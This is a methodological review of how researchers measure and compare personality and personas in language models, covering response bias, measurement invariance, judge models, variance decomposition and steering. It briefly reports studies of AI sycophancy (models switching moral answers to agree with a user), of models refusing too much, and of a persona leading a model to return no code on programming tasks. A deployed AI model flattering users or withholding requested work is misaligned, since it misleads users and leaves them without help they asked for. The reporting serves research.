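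That explanation probably covers only part of the result. If the models had all learned to be agreeable, they should cluster at the high end of agreeableness, but Meyer and colleagues found that they clustered near the midpoint on every trait. Many open models also had far more bias than people do. The explanation is more plausible for the proprietary models, but ten models are too few to settle it.

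Balanced keying also can't remove a bias toward answers that sound good. A model with this bias will agree that it is kind and deny that it is cruel, which raises $\hat\theta$ exactly as real agreeableness would and leaves $\hat b$ near zero.

There is evidence that models differ in more than their bias. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on properties such as arousal, concreteness and morality. After they removed the ratings that all models shared and each model's general lean, an average of 16.9% of the variance was still specific to particular pairings of model and word. These differences were consistent enough that a model's unusual ratings on some properties helped predict its unusual ratings on another. But a model can rate many individual words unusually without being higher on any trait overall, so this finding doesn't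 show that differences in personality scores reflect more than bias.

### Applying the method to personas

Meyer and colleagues tested models only in their default state, so their figures don't show what a persona does to the bias. Their equation does show when it matters. Writing $\Delta$ for the change from baseline to persona,

$$\Delta T = \Delta\theta + (1 - 2p)\,\Delta b$$

A difference in differences therefore has to assume that the persona leaves the bias unchanged, unless exactly half the items are reverse-keyed. Suppose the model from the earlier example now receives an agreeable persona, with these invented results:

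| | Baseline | Persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean on forward-keyed items | 4.2 | 4.8 | +0.6 |
| Mean on reverse-keyed items | 3.6 | 1.6 | −2.0 |
| Trait estimate | 3.3 | 4.6 | +1.3 |
| Bias estimate | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

A forward-keyed questionnaire would show a persona effect of 0.6, a reverse-keyed one 2.0 and a balanced one 1.3.

A strong persona must shrink a large bias, because answers can't go above 5 or below 1. At a trait level of $\theta$, the bias can be at most $2 - |\theta - 3|$, which is 1.7 when $\theta$ is 3.3 but only 0.4 when it is 4.6. On a mostly forward-keyed questionnaire, a model with a strong lean toward high numbers will therefore seem less responsive than it is when a persona raises the trait, and more responsive than it is when a persona lowers it. Contrasting two opposite personas partly avoids this, since the bias must be small at either extreme.

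In practice, researchers can calculate $\hat\theta$ and $\hat b$ for both models, with and without the persona, and compare the models on the change in $\hat\theta$. The change in $\hat b$ is also worth publishing because it shows how much of a raw difference came from answering style.

The IPIP-NEO is nearly balanced, so Mistral 7B Instruct's low alpha for agreeableness could come from erratic answers or from a bias that changes with the wording of the prompt. The forward and reverse means would also help to tell these two causes apart.

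### When the same score means different things

Two models can also give different answers at the same trait level for reasons specific to particular items. Psychologists call a test measurement invariant across groups if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. In a simple model, the answer to an item is

$$x = \tau + \lambda W + \varepsilon$$

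where $W$ is the trait, $\lambda$ (the loading) is how strongly the item reflects it, and $\tau$ (the intercept) is the expected answer when $W$ is zero. Researchers usually test invariance in steps. Configural invariance means that the same items group together in both populations. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts.

Comparing mean scores between models requires scalar invariance. If two models write equally sociable prose but one has learned to deny having a body, that model will disagree with "I like to go to parties" and score lower on extraversion. The lower score reflects a real difference in what the models claim about having bodies rather than in how sociably they write.

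Comparisons of responsiveness depend more on the loadings, because a fixed difference in intercepts cancels in the change from baseline but a difference in loadings doesn't. If the loading is 1.0 in one model and 0.6 in another, a persona that raises the trait by one point in both will raise the first model's score by 1.0 and the second's by 0.6.

To test invariance, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*) gave 100 short personas and the 60 items of the BFI-2 (a newer version of the Big Five Inventory) to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. In people, these items form five clear groups. None of the models reproduced the groups, with or without personas. On a standard index of fit, where 0.95 is acceptable, the five-trait structure scored at most 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.32 for Llama 2. Yet Llama 2's average alpha reached 0.94.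 Because no model showed an acceptable structure, the researchers couldn't go on to test loadings and intercepts.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that such tests often fail between human populations too, and calls them irrelevant as a measure of a model's ability. The human answers in Sühr and colleagues' comparison reached only 0.71 on the same index. This is a fair objection to grading models by how well they fit a human structure, but it doesn't make comparing means safe, because a failure of invariance between two human populations would also undermine a comparison of their means.

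Some newer models do better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people's answers to the Big Five Inventory with the answers of models playing those people. When given the people's demographic details, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b grouped the items as people did. Qwen 3.5 Plus did not, and the items that didn't fit included all four reverse-keyed agreeableness items. Results for several models changed when the personas contained other information, so a model that passes the test with one set of personas may not pass with another.

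These studies compare models with people, but a study of two models needs invariance between the two. A researcher can give both models a few hundred varied personas, treat each persona as a respondent, test whether the loadings and intercepts match, and drop the items that fail for both models.

### Question order, wording and format

A difference between models also has to be larger than the differences that trivial changes to the test produce. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave models the Big Five Inventory and a Dark Triad questionnaire in 250 random orders. They kept earlier questions and answers in the conversation and set the temperature to zero, so only the order changed. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation above 0.3 points in their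 answers to the same item.

That figure is for single items. If the shifts were independent, the average shift across nine items would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1, but a change of order can shift scores on many items in the same direction. A gap of 0.2 points between two models that each took the test once could easily be due to item order.

The usual remedies can have different effects in different models. Asking each item in a fresh conversation eliminates order effects. It also made models under 50 billion parameters much steadier, but the four larger ones less steady. Paraphrasing the items added significant variation only in the larger group. Letting models reason before answering usually increased the variation, and rewriting the items to suit language models didn't reduce it.

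Answers also varied less with a Buddhist monk persona than with the default assistant, and more with a schizophrenia persona. Researchers therefore need to estimate error separately for each combination of model and persona.

Scenario tests avoid some of these problems. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRAIT, for which the researchers had GPT-4 expand 71 questionnaire items into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour and place each in five everyday situations. In one, the user takes walks to clear their head, but inviting friends makes the walks social rather than peaceful. The model chooses among four pieces of advice, two typical of a high scorer on the trait and two of a low scorer. The researchers ask every question with the options in two arrangements and average the probabilities, which reduces the effect of any preference for a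 label or position.

They measured how often answers changed under small alterations, averaged over eight mostly small models:

| Alteration | Big Five Inventory | TRAIT, Big Five items |
|---|---|---|
| Different instructions | 37.2% | 31.6% |
| Different order of options | 62.0% | 33.5% |
| Paraphrased question | 22.9% | 24.5% |

TRAIT is much less sensitive to the order of the options, but no less sensitive to paraphrasing. Its clearest advantage is that models rarely refuse to answer. When responding in free text, they refused 3.1% of its Big Five questions, compared with 53.9% for the Big Five Inventory. Refusals can bias a comparison when one model refuses more often than another.

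The number of scenarios also matters. Across the five situations for a single agreeableness description, models split their answers three to two in about half of cases. Two home-made tests with ten different scenarios each could therefore give quite different results.

Results from TRAIT also suggest that differences in responsiveness aren't only a matter of response bias. Lee and colleagues told four chat models to be high or low on each trait and scored how consistently they chose the matching options. GPT-4 averaged 95.2 out of 100 and Llama 2 7B Chat averaged 73.3, even though the test balances the positions of the options. Some traits were harder to induce than others. High neuroticism averaged only 72.3, compared with 85.6 across all traits at high levels.

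### Whether the score predicts behaviour

A questionnaire could pass every check described so far and still measure only how a model describes itself. *The Personality Illusion* addresses this problem in three stages. The researchers first compared six open base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using three prompts, three temperatures and three repetitions. The tuned versions scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. Their Big Five scores also varied 40% less. On this evidence alone, post-training seems to give models a stable personality.

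The researchers then gave twelve instruction-tuned models tasks that psychologists use to study behaviour. One was a card game that measures risk-taking, and another measured stereotyped word associations. They tested honesty by checking whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. To test sycophancy, they had the model answer a moral dilemma, showed it the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, and recorded whether it changed its answer to agree. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among individual models, only Qwen3 235B did clearly better than chance, at 82%.

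In the last stage, which matters most for persona studies, the researchers gave the models an agreeable persona and tested how well they could detect it from each measure. The persona was easy to detect from agreeableness scores, with standardised regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4 across three ways of writing the prompt. For sycophancy, the coefficients were −0.05 to 0.32. A persona with strong self-control likewise raised self-reported self-control but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

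This may partly reflect a poor match between traits and tasks. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific act, and an agreeable person needn't change their mind about a moral dilemma. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, took up this objection by asking 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for the specific task they were about to do. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average in three of the four tasks, about as well as in people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.07.

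When self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, their correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to about zero for sycophancy. The model had apparently been following what it had just written. Personas made self-reports more consistent across conversations, but didn't restore their link to behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Serapio-García and colleagues, who found that questionnaire scores agreed with social media posts. But posts mostly reflect tone, and a persona probably changes how a model talks more than what it chooses. Rated text may be enough to compare the style of two chatbots, but comparing how they handle money requires observing their financial decisions.

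### Judge models

Ratings of text also reflect the judge's own tendencies. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things assistants do, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers. He compared the models' answers with 2,500 rated samples of their writing. Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, rated the samples, and none rated models from its own company. A panel of 151 people also rated 300 of the samples.

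People and judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51, but the models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. So the gap between self-report and behaviour isn't merely a result of using questions designed for humans.

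On a scale for adapting to and engaging with the user, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with judge models' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The judge models may be biased toward the same idea of a good assistant as the models they rate. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from 25 models and one test with p = 0.042. If the bias is real, researchers who check a questionnaire only against judge models will be too confident in it. Agreement among the judges won't rule this out, because they may all have the same bias.

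### Reading the trait from the network

Another proposal is to take the score from the model's internal state instead of its answers. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call their method Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, or PVNI. It runs the model under a prompt that promotes a trait, one that suppresses it, and a neutral one, and averages the internal states in each case to get $\bar h_{pos}$, $\bar h_{neg}$ and $\bar h_{neu}$. It then calculates how far the neutral state lies along the line from the suppressed state to the promoted one:

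$$c = \frac{\langle \bar h_{neu} - \bar h_{neg},\; \bar h_{pos} - \bar h_{neg} \rangle}{\lVert \bar h_{pos} - \bar h_{neg} \rVert^2}$$

The model writes text under each of the two trait prompts, and a judge model rates the text from 0 to 100, which gives $s_{neg}$ and $s_{pos}$. The final score is $s_{neg} + c\,(s_{pos} - s_{neg})$.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten variants of each test. For extraversion in Qwen2.5 7B, the standard deviation across variants was 2.5 points with PVNI, 12.8 with a 120-item questionnaire and 15.3 with judged free text. PVNI had the smallest spread throughout, although for agreeableness in the same model it was almost equal to that of judged text (0.68 against 0.69).

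A stable score can still be wrong. This model's extraversion score was 42.9 with PVNI and 66.7 on the questionnaire, and the study doesn't show which is closer to how the model behaves. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's preferences affect the end points and that the neutral state may not lie near the line. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

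The score has a further problem when used to compare two models. Suppose the neutral state lies three-quarters of the way along the line in both. If one model's trait prompts produce ratings of 10 and 90, its score is 70. If the other model's trait prompts produce ratings of 30 and 70, its score is 60. The ten-point gap comes entirely from how strongly each model responds to the trait prompts, although the score is supposed to describe its neutral state. Researchers should therefore publish $c$, $s_{neg}$ and $s_{pos}$ alongside the final score.

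### Checks to run

1. Balance the keying. Choose a questionnaire in which half the items for each trait are reverse-keyed, or drop items until that is true, and estimate trait and bias separately in every condition. In choice tasks, put the high-trait option in each position equally often.

2. Shuffle the order. Draw perhaps 50 random orders and use the same ones for both models and all personas, so that any order effect they share cancels. If fresh conversations are closer to how people will use the models, present the items that way and skip the shuffling.

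3. Paraphrase the items. Write several versions of each and calculate the difference between the models for each version. If the sign changes from one version to another, the wording is probably responsible for much of the difference.

4. Add a behavioural measure. Pick a task on which the persona ought to matter, write down the expected direction before running it, and keep it in a separate conversation from the questionnaire.

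5. Use judges from several model families. Hide the model's name and the persona from them, and leave out any judge that shares a developer with either model, since it may favour its relative. Then have people rate a random sample of the same texts. If the judges find a gap between the two models and the people don't, the gap may lie in the judges' taste.

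## Crossing models with personas and dividing the variance

Even with a sound test, a gap between two models under one persona may not hold for other personas. Researchers can check this with a crossed design, giving every persona to every model in several wordings and running each combination several times. They then fit a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much each factor contributes to the variation in scores.

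### The terms of the mixed model

For model $m$, persona $p$, wording $w$ and run $r$, a basic version is

$$Y_{mpwr} = \mu + M_m + P_p + W_w + (MP)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpwr}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The other terms answer different questions:

| Term | Question |
|---|---|
| $M_m$, model | Does this model score higher or lower than the others, averaged over all personas? |
| $P_p$, persona | Does this persona raise or lower scores, averaged over all models? |
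| $W_w$, wording | Does this wording give higher or lower scores than others with the same meaning? |
| $(MP)_{mp}$, interaction | Does this persona affect this model differently from the others? |
| $\varepsilon_{mpwr}$, residual | How much do scores vary between identical runs, or for reasons the equation leaves out? |

The variance share of a factor is the variance of its term divided by the total.

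Differences in responsiveness appear in the interaction, which is whatever remains of a pairing's mean score after subtracting the average effects of its model and its persona:

$$(MP)_{mp} = \bar Y_{mp} - \bar Y_{m} - \bar Y_{p} + \bar Y$$

In the earlier invented example, a persona raised model A's score from 3.0 to 4.5 and model B's from 4.2 to 4.9. A averages 3.75 across the two conditions, the persona condition averages 4.7 across the two models, and the overall mean is 4.15, so A's interaction with the persona is 4.5 − 3.75 − 4.7 + 4.15 = 0.2. With two models and two conditions, the difference in differences (here 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8) is always four times this interaction.

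Distinguishing a real interaction between model and persona from noise requires repeated runs of each pairing. A fuller equation would also let the effect of wording differ between models and between personas.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar equation to data from 12 models, each run 100 times on each of 10 prompts. The models generated uses for a plastic bottle, and one of the prompts gave them a creative persona. For the originality of the ideas, model accounted for 40.9% of the variance, prompt for 36.4%, their interaction for 12.1% and differences between runs for 10.6%. For the number of ideas, model accounted for 51.3% and prompt for only 4.2%. Both sets of shares come from the same responses, so the shares for one outcome measure may not apply to another.

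### Why a handful of models is too few

The model term estimates how much models differ from one another, and each model contributes only one average to that estimate. Suppose a study measures the averages of $k$ models perfectly, and $s^2$ is the variance among them. If the models are a random sample from a normally distributed population with variance $\sigma^2$, then $(k-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% confidence interval for $\sigma^2$:

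| Number of models | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 × estimate | 39.5 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.36 × estimate | 8.3 × estimate |
| 7 | 0.42 × estimate | 4.8 × estimate |
| 12 | 0.50 × estimate | 2.9 × estimate |
| 20 | 0.58 × estimate | 2.1 × estimate |

More runs per model don't narrow these intervals. Adding close relatives of a model already in the study doesn't help much either, because they aren't independent draws.

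Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated three models rating 120 texts under four wordings, five times each. Despite the 7,200 ratings, the estimated variance between models was imprecise, at 0.077 with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136, because there were only three models. Repeated runs of any one combination of model and wording agreed closely, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.94. When Kishore also counted disagreement between models and between wordings as error, the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74. Five runs of one combination raised it only to 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. The exact figures depend on the variances Kishore put into the simulation, but a researcher with a limited budget should usually add wordings and models before adding runs.

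Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, list different rules of thumb for how many groups are enough: five to eight in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. With fewer than five, according to *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology*, the estimated variance may collapse to zero. A model share of 0% from a study of three models is therefore weak evidence that models don't differ.

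The alternative is to treat the models as fixed and draw conclusions only about the models in the study, which is reasonable for someone choosing between two products. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, crossed two models with four conditions (no persona, two software engineers and a research librarian) on 12 programming tasks, with five runs of each combination. Under the librarian persona, the share of tests that Claude Opus 4.8's code passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67, partly because 12 of its 60 responses contained no code. GPT-5.5's share barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.95. The preregistered test of the interaction between model and persona was highly significant. The study therefore shows that these two models respond differently to personas, but two models are too few to estimate how much models in general differ in this respect.

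### A study in which persona took 92.3% of the variance

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger crossed experiments on personas. Seven models were given personas with high, moderate or low levels of the symptoms of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and were also tested with no persona. Each persona came in three formats: a prose description, a paraphrase of it, and a version with numerical ratings such as "Inattention (6/7)". Fifty runs of each combination, minus a few failures, produced 3,473 conversations.

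In each one, the model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three judge models then rated the workday description on the observer version of the questionnaire, without seeing the persona. The variance shares were:

| Source | Self-report | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Prompt format | 0.5% | 0.6% |
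| Residual | 6.8% | 7.2% |

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues conclude that stable self-reports generalise across models. The models did all distinguish the three levels of ADHD, and they did so consistently. But a model share of 0.3% doesn't make the models interchangeable, as their mean self-reports show:

| Model | Default | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 1.4 | 15.7 | 29.4 |
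| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 18.7 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 31.3 |
| GPT 5.1 | 16.1 | 2.2 | 19.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 17.5 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 28.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 12.4 | 0.7 | 17.5 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5 | 2.3 | 17.4 | 25.8 |

With the moderate persona, mean scores ranged from 15.7 for Claude to 22.1 for GPT OSS, a gap of 6.4 points on a 36-point scale. The persona lowered Claude's score by 2.2 points from its default and raised DeepSeek's by 10.8 from its own.

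The model share is small partly because the researchers chose personas that span the scale. The low persona averaged 1.2 and the high one 29.0, a difference of almost 28 points, so a six-point gap between models contributes little to the total variance.

The other reason is that the equation they fitted has terms for persona, model and prompt format but no interaction. The model term therefore captures only the differences between models averaged over personas, and differences under individual personas largely cancel in that average. DeepSeek, for example, is far below the other models by default but above most of them with the high persona. The interaction goes into the residual, which they interpret as variation between runs of the same condition.

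The table is enough to estimate the missing term. Dividing the variation among the 28 means gives 95.7% for persona, 0.6% for model and 3.7% for the interaction, so the interaction is almost six times as large as the model effect. These shares leave out variation between runs, so they aren't directly comparable with the published ones. Without the low and high personas, the default and moderate conditions give 33% for persona, 34% for model and 33% for the interaction. The shares differ because the range of personas is narrower, since the models and their scores are the same in both calculations.

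Prompt format also interacts with persona, which its small share of the variance doesn't show. With the moderate persona, the numerical format averaged 15.1 and the prose format 21.1. With the high persona, the numerical format averaged higher, at 30.1 compared with 28.2 for prose. The formats may not mean quite the same thing, since the numerical version of the moderate persona describes the symptoms as "mild" and the person as "generally functional", while the prose version doesn't. Kishore recommends having two experts confirm that wordings are equivalent before collecting data, because a paraphrase that changes the meaning is a different instrument.

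### What the observers rated

In the default condition, which had no persona, the models averaged 14.7 by self-report but only 2.19 by observer ratings. They reported nearly as many symptoms as the moderate persona did (18.5), but their workday descriptions showed almost none. Response bias may explain part of this, because a model that picks middling answers to every item will score near 18.

The size of the persona effect depends on the measure. Compared with the default, the moderate persona raised the average self-report by 3.8 points and the average observer rating by 13.4.

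The observer ratings also have weaknesses. All three judges were among the tested models, and they differed in severity: Claude gave the high persona an average of 22.3, while GPT 5.1 gave it 16.2. But when five psychologists rated 20 of the descriptions, their averages agreed closely with the judges'. The intraclass correlation was 0.95, though with so few texts the interval ran from 0.57 to 0.99.

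In a second experiment, the researchers had the models talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple follow-up questions. They repeated both measurements after turns 6, 12 and 18, over 1,370 conversations. Self-reports hardly changed, and the high persona's score went from 28.2 to 28.4. Observer ratings for the same persona fell from 17.5 to 15.3 and then to 14.0, and ratings for the moderate persona fell from 13.2 to 10.8.

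The persona may have faded, but the paper gives other possible reasons. The conversation may have drifted to topics where symptoms are less likely to show, the partner did little to provoke symptoms, and judges may treat longer texts differently. Agreement among the judges also fell, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18.

For the high persona, the decline was 5.5 points for GPT 5.1, 4.8 for Llama, 1.6 for Claude and 1.3 for Gemini. The gap between Claude and GPT 5.1 grew from 2.8 points at turn 6 to 6.7 at turn 18, so the result of comparing them depends on the turn. Yet turn accounted for only 1.3% of the variance in observer ratings, again because the personas were so far apart.

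### Other personas, other shares

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the same point about heritability, which is also a variance share. *Diversity and its causes* recounts his argument that the division of variance between genes and environment depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population sampled. A persona share likewise describes a particular set of personas and models.

When the personas are ordinary people, their share of the variance can be much smaller. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave 13 open models of up to 14 billion parameters five personas from a public dataset. They crossed these with five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the labels on the answer options. For many Big Five items, these changes, which should make no difference, explained more of the variation than the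 choice of persona did. This was true of some items even for the largest models. In most models, the instruction and the answer labels had more effect than rewording the persona or the item, so a crossed design that varies only the persona's wording will miss much of the variation that comes from the prompt. Schwager and colleagues caution that their personas may contain too little about personality to move the scores much. Small models may also follow personas less well than the models in the ADHD study.

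In a social setting, the model can matter more than the persona. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built simulated social networks from five open models and rotated which model played which persona. They measured how many comments each agent received per post. In networks of two models, the agent's model explained 10.2% of the variance and its persona explained 8.6%. In networks of four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%.

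These shares measure fit to the same data that produced the estimates, which favours persona because its 43 categories give it more chances to fit noise. When Roytburg and Ippolito predicted held-out data, model explained 32% in the four-model networks and persona −7%, so predictions from persona were worse than guessing the average. This doesn't contradict the ADHD study. Comments measure how other agents react to a post rather than how strongly it shows a trait, and the personas all came from AI agents on one website, so they were probably more alike than people with low and high levels of ADHD.

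### How an interaction can count as a persona effect

The ADHD study left the interaction between model and persona in the residual, whereas *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) adds it to the persona share. The researchers combined five models (Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek v3) with five personas (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate). Each of the 25 combinations answered questions from an online forum and judged which of two other answers was kinder. The researchers turned these judgements into one kindness score per combination, giving more weight to judges that scored well themselves. They attribute 79% of the variance in these scores to persona and 21% to model, and conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

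Their calculation uses the law of total variance. If $T$ is the score of a randomly chosen combination and $m$ is its model, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid m)] + \mathrm{Var}[\mathrm{E}(T \mid m)]$$

The second term is the variance between the models' average scores, which gives the 21%. The first is the average variance *within* a model as its persona changes, which gives the 79%. To see what the first term contains, write each score as $t_{mp} = \mu + a_m + b_p + c_{mp}$, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the model, persona and interaction effects, and each averages to zero over models and over personas. Subtracting a model's own average removes $\mu$ and $a_m$, so the first term is

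$$\mathrm{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid m)] = \overline{(b_p + c_{mp})^2} = \overline{b_p^2} + \overline{c_{mp}^2}$$

where the bar means the average over all combinations. (The cross term disappears because the interaction effects for each persona average to zero.) The 79% is therefore the persona effect *plus* the interaction. A two-by-two table shows how far this can mislead:

| | Persona 1 | Persona 2 | Average |
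|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both models average 0.5, so the variance between models is zero and the formula assigns 100% of the variance to persona. But both personas also average 0.5, so switching persona has no effect on average. All the variance in this table comes from the interaction between model and persona, and grouping the scores by persona first would have assigned 100% of it to model.

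Something close to this happens in practice. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compares personas based on demographic details with personas that add a relevant scenario. Adding the scenario raised GPT-4.1's average score by 7.4 points and lowered GPT-4.1-Mini's by 6.6. The average change across the two models is a gain of only 0.4 points, which hides the much larger effect on each model.

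This problem does not affect the 21% in EigenBench, and that figure supports the claim that the models differ on average across these five personas. The 79% is best read as an upper limit on the average effect of persona. Both figures also depend on which other combinations are in the study, because every combination serves as a judge and the scores are relative.

*Partitioning the forms of genotype-by-environment interaction in the reaction norm analysis* (Waters, van der Werf and colleagues, 2023) separates two kinds of interaction in crop breeding, and the distinction also applies to personas. In a scale-type interaction, the models respond in the same direction but by different amounts, as Mistral and GPT-4o did with the agreeable and disagreeable personas. In a rank-type interaction, the order of the models changes. GPT OSS had the highest self-report with the moderate ADHD persona but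 only the fifth highest with the high ADHD persona. The rank type matters most when choosing a model for a particular character, because the best model for one persona may be a poor choice for another.

### Reporting variance shares

A study that reports variance shares should list its personas with the average score for each, so readers can see how much of the scale they cover. If some personas are extreme, it is worth recalculating the shares without them. The study should also publish the table of means for every pairing of model and persona. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues published theirs, so readers can recover the interaction that their equation left out.

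The interaction between model and persona should be reported separately from the persona effect and the residual. If a design has only one score per pairing, the interaction can't be separated from noise, so the remaining variance should be labeled "interaction and noise".

Variance shares should also be reported with effects in scale units, because variance is in squared units, which makes modest effects look tiny. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who become attached to them, the simulated user's character accounted for only 3.1% of the random variance, compared with 78.9% for the residual. However, its standard deviation was 0.198 times the residual's. The researchers had decided in advance to call the effect negligible only if this ratio was below 0.15, so they reported it as minor and noted that an estimate from four characters is uncertain.

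Every share and effect needs an interval and a statement of what the interval covers. Haase and colleagues give an interval of 40.3% to 41.6% for the share of variance in originality due to the model. They obtained it by resampling the runs within each pairing of model and prompt, so it shows how much the share might change if the same 12 models answered the same 10 prompts again. A different set of models could give a very different share.

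In the ADHD data, the moderate persona raised self-reports by an average of about 3.7 points over the default. Treating all 1,388 conversations in those two conditions as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 3.3 to 4.3. Calculating one change per model and treating the seven changes as the sample gives an interval of about 0 to 7.4. Only the second interval is a fair guide to the persona's average effect in other models, because the first doesn't account for how differently the models responded.

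## Varying how the persona is induced and setting it against the model's own tendency

A crossed design can show that one model responds less to a persona than another, but not why. The model may have a strong tendency of its own that counteracts the persona, or the prompt may be a poor way to induce the persona in that model. Repeating the same prompt won't distinguish between these explanations.

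It can help to induce the same trait by prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, and check whether the models rank in the same order of responsiveness under each method. It can also help to ask for a trait that opposes a model's existing tendency and measure how much of that tendency remains.

### What each result would mean

Suppose the same persona prompt shifts model A's personality less than model B's. If fine-tuning and steering also shift A less, the difference probably comes from the models. Prompting depends on instruction-following, fine-tuning on the examples and settings, and steering on the quality of the vector, so all three are unlikely to fail on the same model by chance. If the order of the models changes from one method to another, at least part of the difference comes from the method.

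The second test is easiest to interpret when the researcher has created the tendency by fine-tuning. Let $s_0$ be the unmodified model's score, $s_T$ its score after training, $s_P$ the unmodified model's score under an opposing prompt, and $s_{TP}$ the trained model's score under that prompt. The share of the training effect that survives is

$$R = \frac{s_{TP} - s_P}{s_T - s_0}$$

An $R$ of 1 means the prompt left the effect of training intact, 0 means it removed the effect, and a negative value means it reversed the effect. $R$ is erratic when training had little effect to begin with.

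| Result | Points to | Rule out first |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep their order under every method | The models | Response bias or a ceiling that affects every method |
| The order changes with the method | The method | Noise, or methods applied at unequal strength |
| The tendency survives an opposing persona | Training | A prompt too weak to oppose anything |
| The tendency disappears | A prompt that can override training on this measure | A floor or ceiling that hides what is left |

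### Applying each method at a fair strength

Comparing two models at the same steering strength can be unfair, because a strength that suits one may be too high for the other. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and found that trait expression rose with steering strength, peaked and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. Banayeeanzade and colleagues pushed each method as far as they could without spoiling the text, discarding settings that scored below 4 out of 5 for fluency. Applying this rule to each model separately gives a fairer comparison.

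The methods also suit different personas. Bas and Novak found steering about as effective as prompting for personality traits, with steering averaging 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A steering vector can make a model more anxious or more sociable, but it apparently can't give it the facts of a person's life. Disagreement between the methods is therefore more informative for a trait than for a famous person, whom steering is likely to imitate badly in any model.

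Steering can also fail to change a trait, depending on the model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) ran the same steering procedure on Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait "natural" if the model already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added little, "steerable" if it started lower and gained at least 10 points, and "intractable" otherwise. Of 19 general traits, including the Big Five, Qwen had 16 steerable, three natural and none intractable, while gpt-oss had seven steerable, seven natural and four intractable.

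That looks like a more resistant model, but the seven natural traits had little room to rise, so only the four intractable ones suggest resistance. The nineteenth trait, "evil", got no label because gpt-oss refused to write the examples needed to compute the vector. A vector taken from a fine-tuned version of the model did work. The scores also came from gpt-oss itself as the judge model, although its ratings followed similar curves to GPT-4.1-mini's on the three traits the researchers checked.

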